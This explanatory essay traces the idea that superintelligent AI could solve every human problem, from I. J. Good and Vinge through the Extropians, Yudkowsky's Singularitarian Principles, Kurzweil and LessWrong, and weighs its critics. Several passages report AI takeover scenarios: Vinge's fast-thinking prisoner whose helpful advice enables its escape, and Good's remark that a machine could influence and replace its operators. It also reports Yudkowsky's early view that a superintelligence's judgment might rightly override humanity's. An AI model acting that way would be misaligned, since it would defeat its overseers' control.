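# The hope that machine intelligence can solve all human problems: its history among singularitarians and rationalists, and its critics

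## What is the hope, and what would have to be true for it to be right?

The hope is that a capable enough artificial intelligence could solve every human problem that has a solution, if people direct it well. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers first held versions of this idea in the 1950s. Small internet communities of futurists took it up in the 1990s, and executives of the largest AI companies now describe AI in similar terms. Critics doubt the forecast, and some call the hope a religion.

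The plainest statement of the hope comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist who co-founded the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) was a kind of charter for people who wanted to create greater-than-human intelligence. In it, he wrote that he was on track to heal the planet by "solving, quite literally, all the problems of the world". He listed evils he meant to end permanently, including child abuse, cruelty, death, terror, torture and tyranny, but immediately added that this could never be a promise. Elsewhere in it, he accepted that the good outcome might be unattainable, because superintelligent machines might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity.

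### The basic terms

Computation means following exact rules, step by step, to turn one set of symbols into another, as when a calculator adds two numbers. A general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can carry out any computation that any other computer can. If thinking is a kind of computation, a machine can in principle think. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), a critic of the hope, points out that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, so what is possible in principle may be far from possible in practice.

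Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that do work for which people need intelligence. Most current systems learn from large numbers of examples. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it could only play chess. The scientific community can do things no single scientist can, but it does not qualify either because it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect.

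Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, or what humanity intends, and the two may differ. Yudkowsky's early name for an aligned machine was "Friendly AI", the subject of his long technical treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

The step from clever machines to superintelligence rests on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human ability would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

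Whether machine intelligence would explode depends on *r*, the average number of further improvements of about the same size that each improvement to a machine leads to. If *r* is below 1, the chain dies out after 1/(1 − *r*) improvements, counting the first, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* stays above 1, the chain continues until physics or a shortage of something stops it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning in formal steps and identified this as its weak point. The argument requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and they might not. A 10 percent gain might yield only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would then end up about a fifth more intelligent than when they started, however many generations they went through.

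Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many writers call the intelligence explosion "the singularity", but they also use the word for other things. Yudkowsky distinguished three meanings in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

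The first meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change, in which technology feeds on itself and so develops ever faster. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The strong form of the thesis is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which allow people to forecast when a given invention will arrive. The second meaning, the event horizon, comes from Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who brought the word into use. In this sense, people can no longer foresee what will happen once minds greater than ours exist, just as you couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves unless you played chess as well as it did. The third meaning is Good's intelligence explosion.

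Yudkowsky observed that the mild forms of these theses support each other, while the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 assumes, contrary to Vinge, that people can predict a world containing much smarter minds and, contrary to Good, that those minds will not speed up the trend.

Only the intelligence explosion makes intelligence itself the cause of what follows, because intelligence produces more intelligence, which then produces the technology. In accelerating change, technology as a whole drives progress, and a thinking machine is one more product of it. A believer in accelerating change could expect economic growth to end poverty and hunger without any superintelligence, and *The Singularitarian Principles* allowed for people who did. The event horizon is a less clear case. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman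 intellect as essential, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". But his thesis concerns the limits of human foresight. Taken strictly, it undercuts the hope, because nobody can say that an unpredictable future will contain no poverty. LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community (a movement to improve human reasoning, much of it concerned with AI), mostly uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion.

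Public usage is looser. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew on all three meanings in one short essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", that progress is "one smooth curve", and that AI's contribution to AI research was an early form of self-improvement. In July 2026 he went further and said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as the point at which the technology can improve itself.

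The claim that an intelligence explosion will happen does not by itself imply that machines will solve human problems. Chalmers notes that people care about particular capacities, such as the capacity to do science, bring about world peace, or be happy. Each of these would grow along with machine intelligence only if it is tied to the self-amplifying capacity. He finds this tie more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

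### How much does the hope promise?

The mildest version of the hope is that AI will help with many problems. Almost nobody disputes this, and even Kelly expects that some of the hardest problems in business and science will need new kinds of machine thinking combined with our own. A bolder version is that AI will solve most technical problems, such as curing diseases, supplying energy or proving theorems, where solutions can be tested. The strongest version, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2000, is that machine intelligence will solve everything solvable, including tyranny and despair.

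Writers move between these claims, sometimes within a sentence. Bostrom found it hard to name a problem that a superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve." The words "at least help" would make that true even if the machine were merely useful. His next sentence makes the much bolder claim that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, meaning the ability to build things atom by atom, could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. GOOD's *Why the Fuss About Intelligence* claims more modestly that smarter beings could solve "many of the problems" people find hard, but its examples run from aging to inequality and war, so it limits the number of problems but not their kind.

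"Solvable" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on superintelligence. If it meant "solvable by a superintelligence", the strongest version of the hope would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. A fairer reading is that a problem is solvable if some physically possible course of action would end it, even if no one has thought of it. Tyranny is solvable in this sense, because people have ended tyrannies before. Faster-than-light travel is not, though Yudkowsky once believed a superintelligence would surely achieve it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he later gave that belief as an example of how far his enthusiasm had carried him.

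### The four premises

Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments as premises and conclusions, so everyone can see what an opponent has to deny. The strongest version of the hope is right only if four premises are all true.

1. Machines can surpass people at all intellectual work.
2. Human problems are at bottom a matter of finding the right answer or the right action.
3. Lack of intelligence is what holds solutions up, and enough of it can obtain whatever else they need.
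4. Once people have safely directed the machine, the rest follows.

The milder versions of the hope require fewer assumptions. AI can help with many problems even if all four premises are false as stated. For AI to solve most technical problems, premises 1 and 3 would have to hold for technical work, and people would need enough control over the machine that it does the work they set it.

Kelly made an earlier list of five assumptions that he thinks lie behind talk of superintelligence, and he finds no evidence for any of them. The last is that an exploding superintelligence "can solve most of our problems". Two others are that AI is already improving exponentially and that intelligence can grow without limit. The hope doesn't depend on either of these two. It requires machines to become intelligent enough eventually, though not necessarily soon, and that would take much less than infinite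 intelligence.

Chalmers offers two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will in time be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. By themselves, these arguments support only human-level machine intelligence. To go beyond that level, he relies on the likelihood that engineers can keep improving a program or a learning method after it first matches people. He also measures intelligence only by a system's output, which suits the hope well because a cure works whether or not the machine that found it was conscious.

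Kelly replies that intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and he argues that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is an argument against ranking all minds on a single scale with people in the middle. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, because a collection of specialised machines could satisfy that premise together. Kelly concedes something close to this for physical work, where machines as a class outperform the human body, although no single machine does.

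Believers argue least for premise 2. Bostrom comes nearest to stating it, but only conditionally. He says a superintelligence would do better than people at moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", and that the same goes for questions of policy. The premise therefore depends heavily on how far such problems are cognitive. Cancer fits it well, since there is presumably some treatment to find. But when two peoples claim the same land, each may know every relevant fact and still want it, so the premise fits that problem badly.

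Yudkowsky makes the clearest case for premise 3 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Power of Intelligence*. Our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree, yet their descendants made steel and nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon. When people object that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money, he answers that humans invented both guns and money, so these apparent outside limits on intelligence are its own products. He concludes that intelligence could plausibly produce both a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and cures for cancer and aging.

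The history is right, but it took many millennia and very large numbers of people trying things out on the world. Kelly calls the mistake he sees here "thinkism". He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how a cell ages, because somebody must run the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Altman's version of the premise includes more than intelligence. He writes that intelligence and energy have been the "fundamental limiters" on progress, and that with plenty of both "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. If intelligence cannot supply good governance, premise 3 is false as it stands, and if it can, Altman had no need to mention it.

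Premise 4 is about the order of work. Altman suggests solving the alignment problem and then concentrating on making superintelligence cheap and widely available, much as the founders of the AI company DeepMind planned to solve intelligence first and use it to solve everything else. Bostrom gives a reason to think the first success would last. An agent with one goal has no reason to give itself a different one, so a machine that starts out friendly should stay friendly. But he also described ways a project could achieve its aim and still go wrong. The makers might build a machine that serves only them, or the machine might bring about a "false utopia" that people find attractive but that has irreversibly lost something essential. The plausibility of premise 4 therefore depends on what "safely directed" means. The premise is doubtful if the phrase means only that the machine obeys its operators,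 and nearly true by definition if the phrase rules out every way of going wrong.

People who fear superintelligence often accept premises 1 to 3 as readily as people who long for it, since a machine powerful enough to end all disease would also be powerful enough to end humanity. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, but left open whether this would lead to utopia or to extermination. The two camps disagree about how hard it is to meet the condition in premise 4. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care about nothing except making paperclips, his own example from 2003. Yudkowsky has belonged to both camps. His institute came to describe its aim as reducing the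 risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*), and in April 2026 he published an essay called "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction". Because the hope and the fear share premises, critics can attack both together. Kelly directed his five objections at the story of an AI takeover, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a *Review of SuperIntelligence*, Bostrom's later book, remarked on the "almost omnipotent" machine that the danger presupposes. The fear depends on fewer premises than the hope, however, because a machine could kill everyone even if premise 2 were false and most human problems had no right answer.

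## How did a conjecture about clever machines become a movement?

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote a program they called the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference between the two and looked for a move that would reduce it. If the rules did not yet allow that move, the program first tried to reach a state where they did. The procedure was separate from the facts about any one problem, so the same program could find simple proofs in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But a person first had to write out each problem as a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted moves. Few human problems come in that form, so the program was much less general than its name suggested.

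A few mathematicians were already asking where such machines might lead, and *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on LessWrong, collects some of their remarks (lukeprog, 2012). John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, suggested in 1949 that machines above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves, in a process that could become "explosive". Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip people before long, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

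The word "singularity" came from another of von Neumann's remarks. In a 1958 memorial tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

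### Good's last invention

Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, brought the ideas together in a lecture for IBM on 17 December 1958. IBM printed it the following June, so later writers date it to 1959. Most of the lecture concerned the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to tell shapes apart. Near the end, Good supposed that engineers had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and set it to design a better one. He predicted that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, with utopia or extermination to follow. He added that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

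Good also worried about the pace of change. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a critical size, and that soon afterwards there would be a great many very good ones. He recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, within a range of about thirteen to thirty.

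In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) extended the idea from science to politics. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one equal to a human baby, and then, for only a little more money, one equal to the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine would then make "giant strides every month". Good thought the machines could also give useful political and economic advice, and would have to, because the end of disease would cause overpopulation and efficient robots would cause unemployment. He wanted a single oracle under United Nations control, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to join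 together.

Good was half joking, but he saw that the advice would work only if it was sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Many later believers overlooked his point that a right answer helps only if people accept it. In a note at the end, the book's editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. His example of psychical research was a poor one, since there may be nothing there to find.

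Good opened his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by declaring that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The intelligence explosion followed from that definition, but Good still had to show that someone would build the machine. The computing expert B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the price. He gave no reason for that estimate, although his whole argument depends on the step from human intelligence to ultraintelligence being fairly cheap.

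Good then drew his famous conclusion that after the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never have to invent anything again, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would tell them truthfully only if it was already docile. Its initial docility must therefore come from somewhere else, and the closest thing to a source in the paper is the idea of teaching the machine like a child, with rewards and punishments.

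Good also tried to price the machine. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, so Good used "one Keynes" as a unit and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million. On those figures, the project would cost a billionth of the machine's value, so a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify it. But this calculation ignores the uncertain sign. If a bad machine would do as much harm as a good one would do good, and *q* is the chance that a successful project turns out well, then the expected value of success is (2*q* − 1) million Keyneses, which is negative whenever *q* is below one half. Raising the machine's potential value doesn't change this, because the potential harm rises equally.

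Much of the paper is about how brains store memory and meaning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, learn through reinforcement and be very good with language, which fairly describes today's leading systems. He also thought, wrongly, that one would probably exist before 2000. He wrote that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men".

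According to lukeprog, Good argued in 1970 that being ready to switch off the power would not be enough, because a clever machine could influence who its operators were and then replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the matter. In 1982 he considered building the machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of philosophy, including how to make a machine ethical, since people had made so little headway in 2,500 years. People would then have to trust the machine before they knew what made it trustworthy.

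### Vinge's warning

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The abstract predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

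He expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran these mental trials much faster still would be as far from us as we are from other animals, and changes that people had expected to be a million years away might come within a century.

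Vinge's essay rejects Good's idea of a docile machine. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could devise helpful advice that also made escape possible. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build less restricted ones. Competition would also defeat bans, he argued, because automation offered such large military, economic and even artistic advantages that a country outlawing it would only ensure that someone else gained them first.

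Vinge feared human extinction, but thought it might not be the worst outcome. Superhuman minds might keep human-level ones as components, some of which would only process signals. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he became unsure. A reviewer had pointed out that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that had evolved through deadly competition.

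Vinge then supposed that everything went well, so that people became their own successors and could live as long as the universe allowed. But after a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living, it would have to keep growing until it had little fellow feeling left for the person it had once been. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. If he was right, the hope could come true without giving the people who held it what they wanted.

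### The Extropians and the first Singularitarians

The people who turned these speculations into a common cause met on the internet. The Extropians, a group of mostly libertarian technology enthusiasts, launched a mailing list in 1991. They took their name from "extropy", a measure of a system's intelligence, order and capacity for improvement, meant as the opposite of entropy. Their leading thinker was the philosopher Max More, president of the Extropy Institute. In *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), he called their outlook a kind of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. His seven principles were perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking.

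Machine intelligence had only a modest place in this programme, where More listed it as one of many technologies that would speed up change, along with genetic engineering, life extension and migration into space. Two of his principles even count against the hope that it can solve all human problems. Under practical optimism, he rejected faith that an external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", would solve our problems, because such faith makes people passive. A superintelligence that ends poverty while people wait looks like one more external force. Under open society, he rejected utopias and central control because no group of experts can understand a whole society of people "like themselves". A believer in superintelligence could reply that a machine would not be like the people it advised, and More's principles don't address that reply.

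Mark Plus, another Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in the early 1990s for someone who believes in the singularity. Yudkowsky made it the name of a cause. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he advised, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

He explained the hurry in an essay of the same year, *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs as capable as human researchers take over the work. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, the next in three, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, within which the number of doublings has no limit. He also argued that problems are hard only relative to a mind's level, and that every problem would be obvious to a mind of a high enough level. This is a very strong form of premise 3, and it assumes premise 2.

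### Thirteen futurists examine the singularity

By 1998 the idea had spread widely enough for the economist Robin Hanson to organise a debate. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, including Hanson himself. Vinge replied to each of them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians' mailing list. Most of the commentators, even as they criticised the idea, expected very advanced technology and wanted much of what Vinge described.

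Hanson's own objection was that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder. Students learn how to learn, but extra schooling eventually helps them less. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet chips had kept improving at the same rate because design work had become harder too. In Yudkowsky's sum, if each doubling of speed takes twice as much work as the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and a doubling still takes two years. The explosion can happen only if difficulty grows more slowly than the ability to deal with it.

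More had no doubt that AI would reach human level, but he saw no reason why superintelligence should follow at once, since human researchers had not yet managed to make people much smarter. A very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford compared these obstacles to a resistive term in an equation, which stops a quantity from going to infinity. He argued that nothing works perfectly and that any group that raced ahead would still need supplies and protection from everyone left behind.

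Several others distrusted extrapolation from growth curves. Alexander Chislenko observed that enthusiasts had plotted population growth, then energy use, then the expansion into space, moving on to the next each time a curve flattened. He and his son once worked out when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Peter McCluskey wanted people to expect an S-shaped curve, and thought the word "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking. Anders Sandberg asked whether new technologies spread faster than their owners can pull ahead. He thought no small group could get far ahead in every field, because it would not have all the necessary expertise.

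Vinge's claim that the future would be unknowable drew the most criticism. Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge had combined: that progress would become extremely steep, that superintelligence would exist, and that nobody could predict what came next. He pointed out that if the third were true, there would be no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. He thought the values of the machine's builders would give some guide to the result. Damien Sullivan argued that a person with enough time and information could follow anything a superior mind had worked out, much as a slow computer can run a fast one's program, though he allowed that some ideas might be too big for a human memory. Hanson similarly argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas we can.

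The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would want to dominate us. People and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, yet neither has displaced the other. He also listed things that no machine could do, however intelligent. Relativity appears to rule out signals faster than light, quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and computer scientists have proved that some problems take an impractical amount of time or memory. Vinge replied that he had suggested that, after the singularity, people could attain any goal they could state, so long as success was objectively measurable. He accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions. Vinge's suggestion is narrower than Yudkowsky's promise to end all evils, because it leaves out goals that people cannot measure or agree on.

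The novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of attempts to reach a higher state of being through knowledge, along with Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics and the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s. He still thought some kind of singularity was likely, because he saw self-destruction as the main alternative. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called it "the Spike", wondered whether people were waiting for a god in a machine, but defended the prospect of very long lives against the claim that life needs death to have meaning. Mitchell Porter proposed listing the assumptions on which the scenarios differ, making a grid of all the combinations and looking at the empty cells.

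In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) retreated to claiming that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technology kept advancing, and that subsequent progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson found that wording hard to object to and turned to the question of timing. The milder claim is easier to defend, and it also suits the hope better, because people can plan for a future they understand a little.

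Yudkowsky, the remaining commentator, went furthest in the other direction. He said his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. He couldn't work out what was ultimately good, but he thought a superintelligence would be better at doing so, so creating one was the best goal in the meantime. If it exterminated us, he believed, it would have reasons we would agree with if we were as intelligent. He admitted that this assumed moral questions have true answers, and that if they don't, he could be "suicidally wrong". He also advised against giving an AI goals of our choosing, since it might reinterpret words such as "serve" and "humans" in ways nobody intended.

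Vinge replied that these comments moved him, and that this was a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had called the singularity both good and practically inevitable, and Vinge noted that many of the most successful ideologies had been promoted with the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

### What the Principles asked of a Singularitarian

*The Singularitarian Principles*, which appeared on the first day of 2000, gave the cause a definition. Yudkowsky rejected the older meaning of "Singularitarian", which covered people who merely held the idea, and reserved the word for those who act to bring the event about. Four of his principles set the terms of membership:

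- Singularity: members may disagree about what the singularity will be like, from very fast economic growth to events beyond imagining, but it is central to their ideals.
- Activism: a Singularitarian works to make it happen and looks for opportunities to help.
- Ultratechnology: it is a natural event that people cause with technology, as he put it by pressing a button and not by chanting a spell. Religious believers could join if they kept their beliefs out of the engineering.
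- Globalism: it must be for everyone. A person who wants to become a god and leave the rest of humanity behind doesn't qualify.

None of the four requires a belief that the outcome will be good for people. A Singularitarian must think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable, but Yudkowsky allowed that such a person might expect superintelligence to exterminate humanity, so long as they expected to die with everyone else.

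The hope appears in the Apotheosis principle, one of several that he offered as descriptions of the community, not as tests. It includes a promise to end the evils of the world, but he also looked forward to every human being growing in mind and in strength of personality, "not for a billion years" but forever. He observed that 150,000 people die every day, and said he no longer felt guilty about any of these deaths because he was working to stop them all. If the singularity would end death, each year of delay would mean about 55 million more deaths, which helps explain why speed mattered so much to him.

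Under the Intelligence principle, he gave what he called the ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. Each time he had learned a deep new argument, he had found that his earlier self would have got everything wrong, and he expected at least as many such arguments were still to come. He added that anyone who argues against relying on intelligence is using intelligence to do it. This is a good reason to be humble about present opinions, and it suggests that a wiser mind would correct many of them. It is much less relevant to problems that don't come from mistaken opinions, such as hunger, since a hungry person usually knows what is wrong.

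The Nonsuppression principle was that Singularitarians should not try to ban technologies, even dangerous ones. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet, so AI had to come first, but he still opposed restricting nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that once legislators had regulated one advanced technology, they would go on to regulate AI. He also feared that futurists who each tried to suppress the technology they disliked would only weaken one another. He accepted limits on the spread of dangerous technologies but not on their development, and compared both to nuclear weapons policy.

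In a related argument in the document, Yudkowsky wrote that someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that superintelligence was the better bet because "at least intelligence can have conscience". But if a superintelligence might also have no conscience, building one first is no protection, and the race could end in disaster with either technology. By April 2026, when he published "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", he had come to support the kind of remedy that his Nonsuppression principle ruled out.

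### From speed to Friendly AI

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, fellow enthusiasts who helped fund it. Its first aim, which followed from his writings of the 1990s, was to hasten the singularity by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own design.

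The change of direction shows in the Principles, which Yudkowsky revised in April 2001. He wrote there that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would amount to kindness or love as people understand them. "Now, with the invention of Friendly AI," he added, "things have gotten a bit more complicated."

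In 1998 Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to impose goals on an AI, because a free mind would find the right ones. But if there is no objective good for it to find, it will act on whatever goals its makers left in it, and they are responsible for those goals whether they chose them or not. In his 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*, he tried to explain how to choose them. He wanted a machine that could think about moral questions at least as well as people can, and could therefore correct its makers' mistakes, rather than a list of moral rules. One version of this machine would respect each person's choices.

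For a time, Yudkowsky wanted a machine that was both friendly and built soon. The revised text still says that humanity's best chance of survival is to create the singularity as fast as possible, and it still treats the arrival of nanotechnology as a deadline. But making a machine safe takes time that could go into building it sooner, and anyone who thinks an unfriendly superintelligence would be fatal has to put safety first. Yudkowsky had moved from believing that premise 4 would hold without special effort to seeing it as the main problem.

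### Kurzweil's forecast

Most people who heard of the singularity in these years heard of it from Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. By then, he calculated, the non-biological intelligence created each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He expected people to merge with the machines rather than hand their problems over to a separate mind, and to defeat disease, ageing and poverty on the way.

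Kurzweil based his argument on what he called the law of accelerating returns. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but another then replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and overall progress keeps accelerating. Chislenko had looked at similar histories and seen people switch to a new measure whenever growth in the old one stopped. Kurzweil's account fits computing better, because the measure stayed the same while the technology changed. But past replacements do not guarantee another, and faster computing does not by itself cure disease or bring peace.

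Kurzweil's mathematics also differs from Yudkowsky's. In a plain exponential, a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Something that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in thirty years, but it stays on trend and never becomes infinite. In Yudkowsky's sum of 1996, the intervals shrink, so the quantity grows without limit within four years of the start. Kurzweil could therefore give dates decades ahead, while Yudkowsky expected any smooth trend to fail once machines began to do the research.

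Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also asked different things of their readers. For Kurzweil, a "singularitarian" was someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life, which is close to the older meaning that Yudkowsky had rejected. If the singularity will arrive on schedule anyway, it makes sense to prepare for it and stay healthy until it does, and Kurzweil wrote at length about how to live long enough. Yudkowsky had printed T-shirts in the 1990s that read "Singularity 2005", but he called this a target and not a prediction, because the singularity would come when people made it happen. By 2005 he would have added that it mattered very much who those people were and how careful they were.

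Vinge had become more cautious than either of them. In a talk to computer engineers in April 2005, he presented the singularity as one of several scenarios. In another, hardware and software stop improving, and programmers thousands of years from now choose between digging through ancient code and writing new code from scratch. He had been "peddling" the singularity "for a long time", since a magazine column in 1983, and he admitted that it was "a little extreme".

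## What did the rationalist community keep of the hope, and what did it change?

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky ran SL4, a mailing list for people interested in transhumanism and superintelligent AI. Its first message went out in February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. He wanted people who could help him think about Friendly AI, but most of them disappointed him. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes how he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs. He went largely quiet to work on the problem himself, but made less progress than he wanted. So he decided to teach the necessary reasoning skills first, then find and train AI researchers among the people who learned them.

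He did this teaching on blogs. In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias with sponsorship from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky became its other main writer. Yudkowsky posted every day from August 2007 to May 2009. In *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own website, he put the traffic at about a quarter of a million page views a month. In February 2009 he founded LessWrong as a community blog and moved his essays there.

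Friendly AI seemed to need unusually good reasoning because the first serious mistake with a superintelligence might kill everyone, so researchers would have to find their mistakes by thinking rather than by trial and error. Yudkowsky also wanted supporters. In *Rationality*, an essay on what different causes have in common, he wrote that some causes take more rationality than usual to appreciate, and that his institute was an extreme case. After years of "bogging down", he had therefore turned to "creating rationalists", accepting that many of them would work on something else. Friendly AI and human rationality also shared their mathematics, since probability theory and decision theory describe good reasoning in both machines and people.

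### Belief and intelligence in bits

Yudkowsky's essays treat a belief as a probability that should change with the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the odds that a patient has a rare disease are 1 to 1,024. A test result that is twice as likely in people with the disease as in people without it doubles the odds to 1 to 512. Each doubling is one bit of evidence, so ten independent results like this provide ten bits and make the odds even. People rarely have exact figures, but the rule still exposes some common mistakes. A horoscope that would sound right to anybody is equally likely to sound right whether or not astrology works, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about astrology.

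Yudkowsky also measured the power to get results in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay of October 2008, he described optimisation as steering the future into a small part of what could have happened. If *p* is the share of possible outcomes that an agent ranks at least as high as the one it got, its optimisation power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. Setting one two-way switch correctly takes one bit. Setting ten takes ten bits, because only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements is correct.

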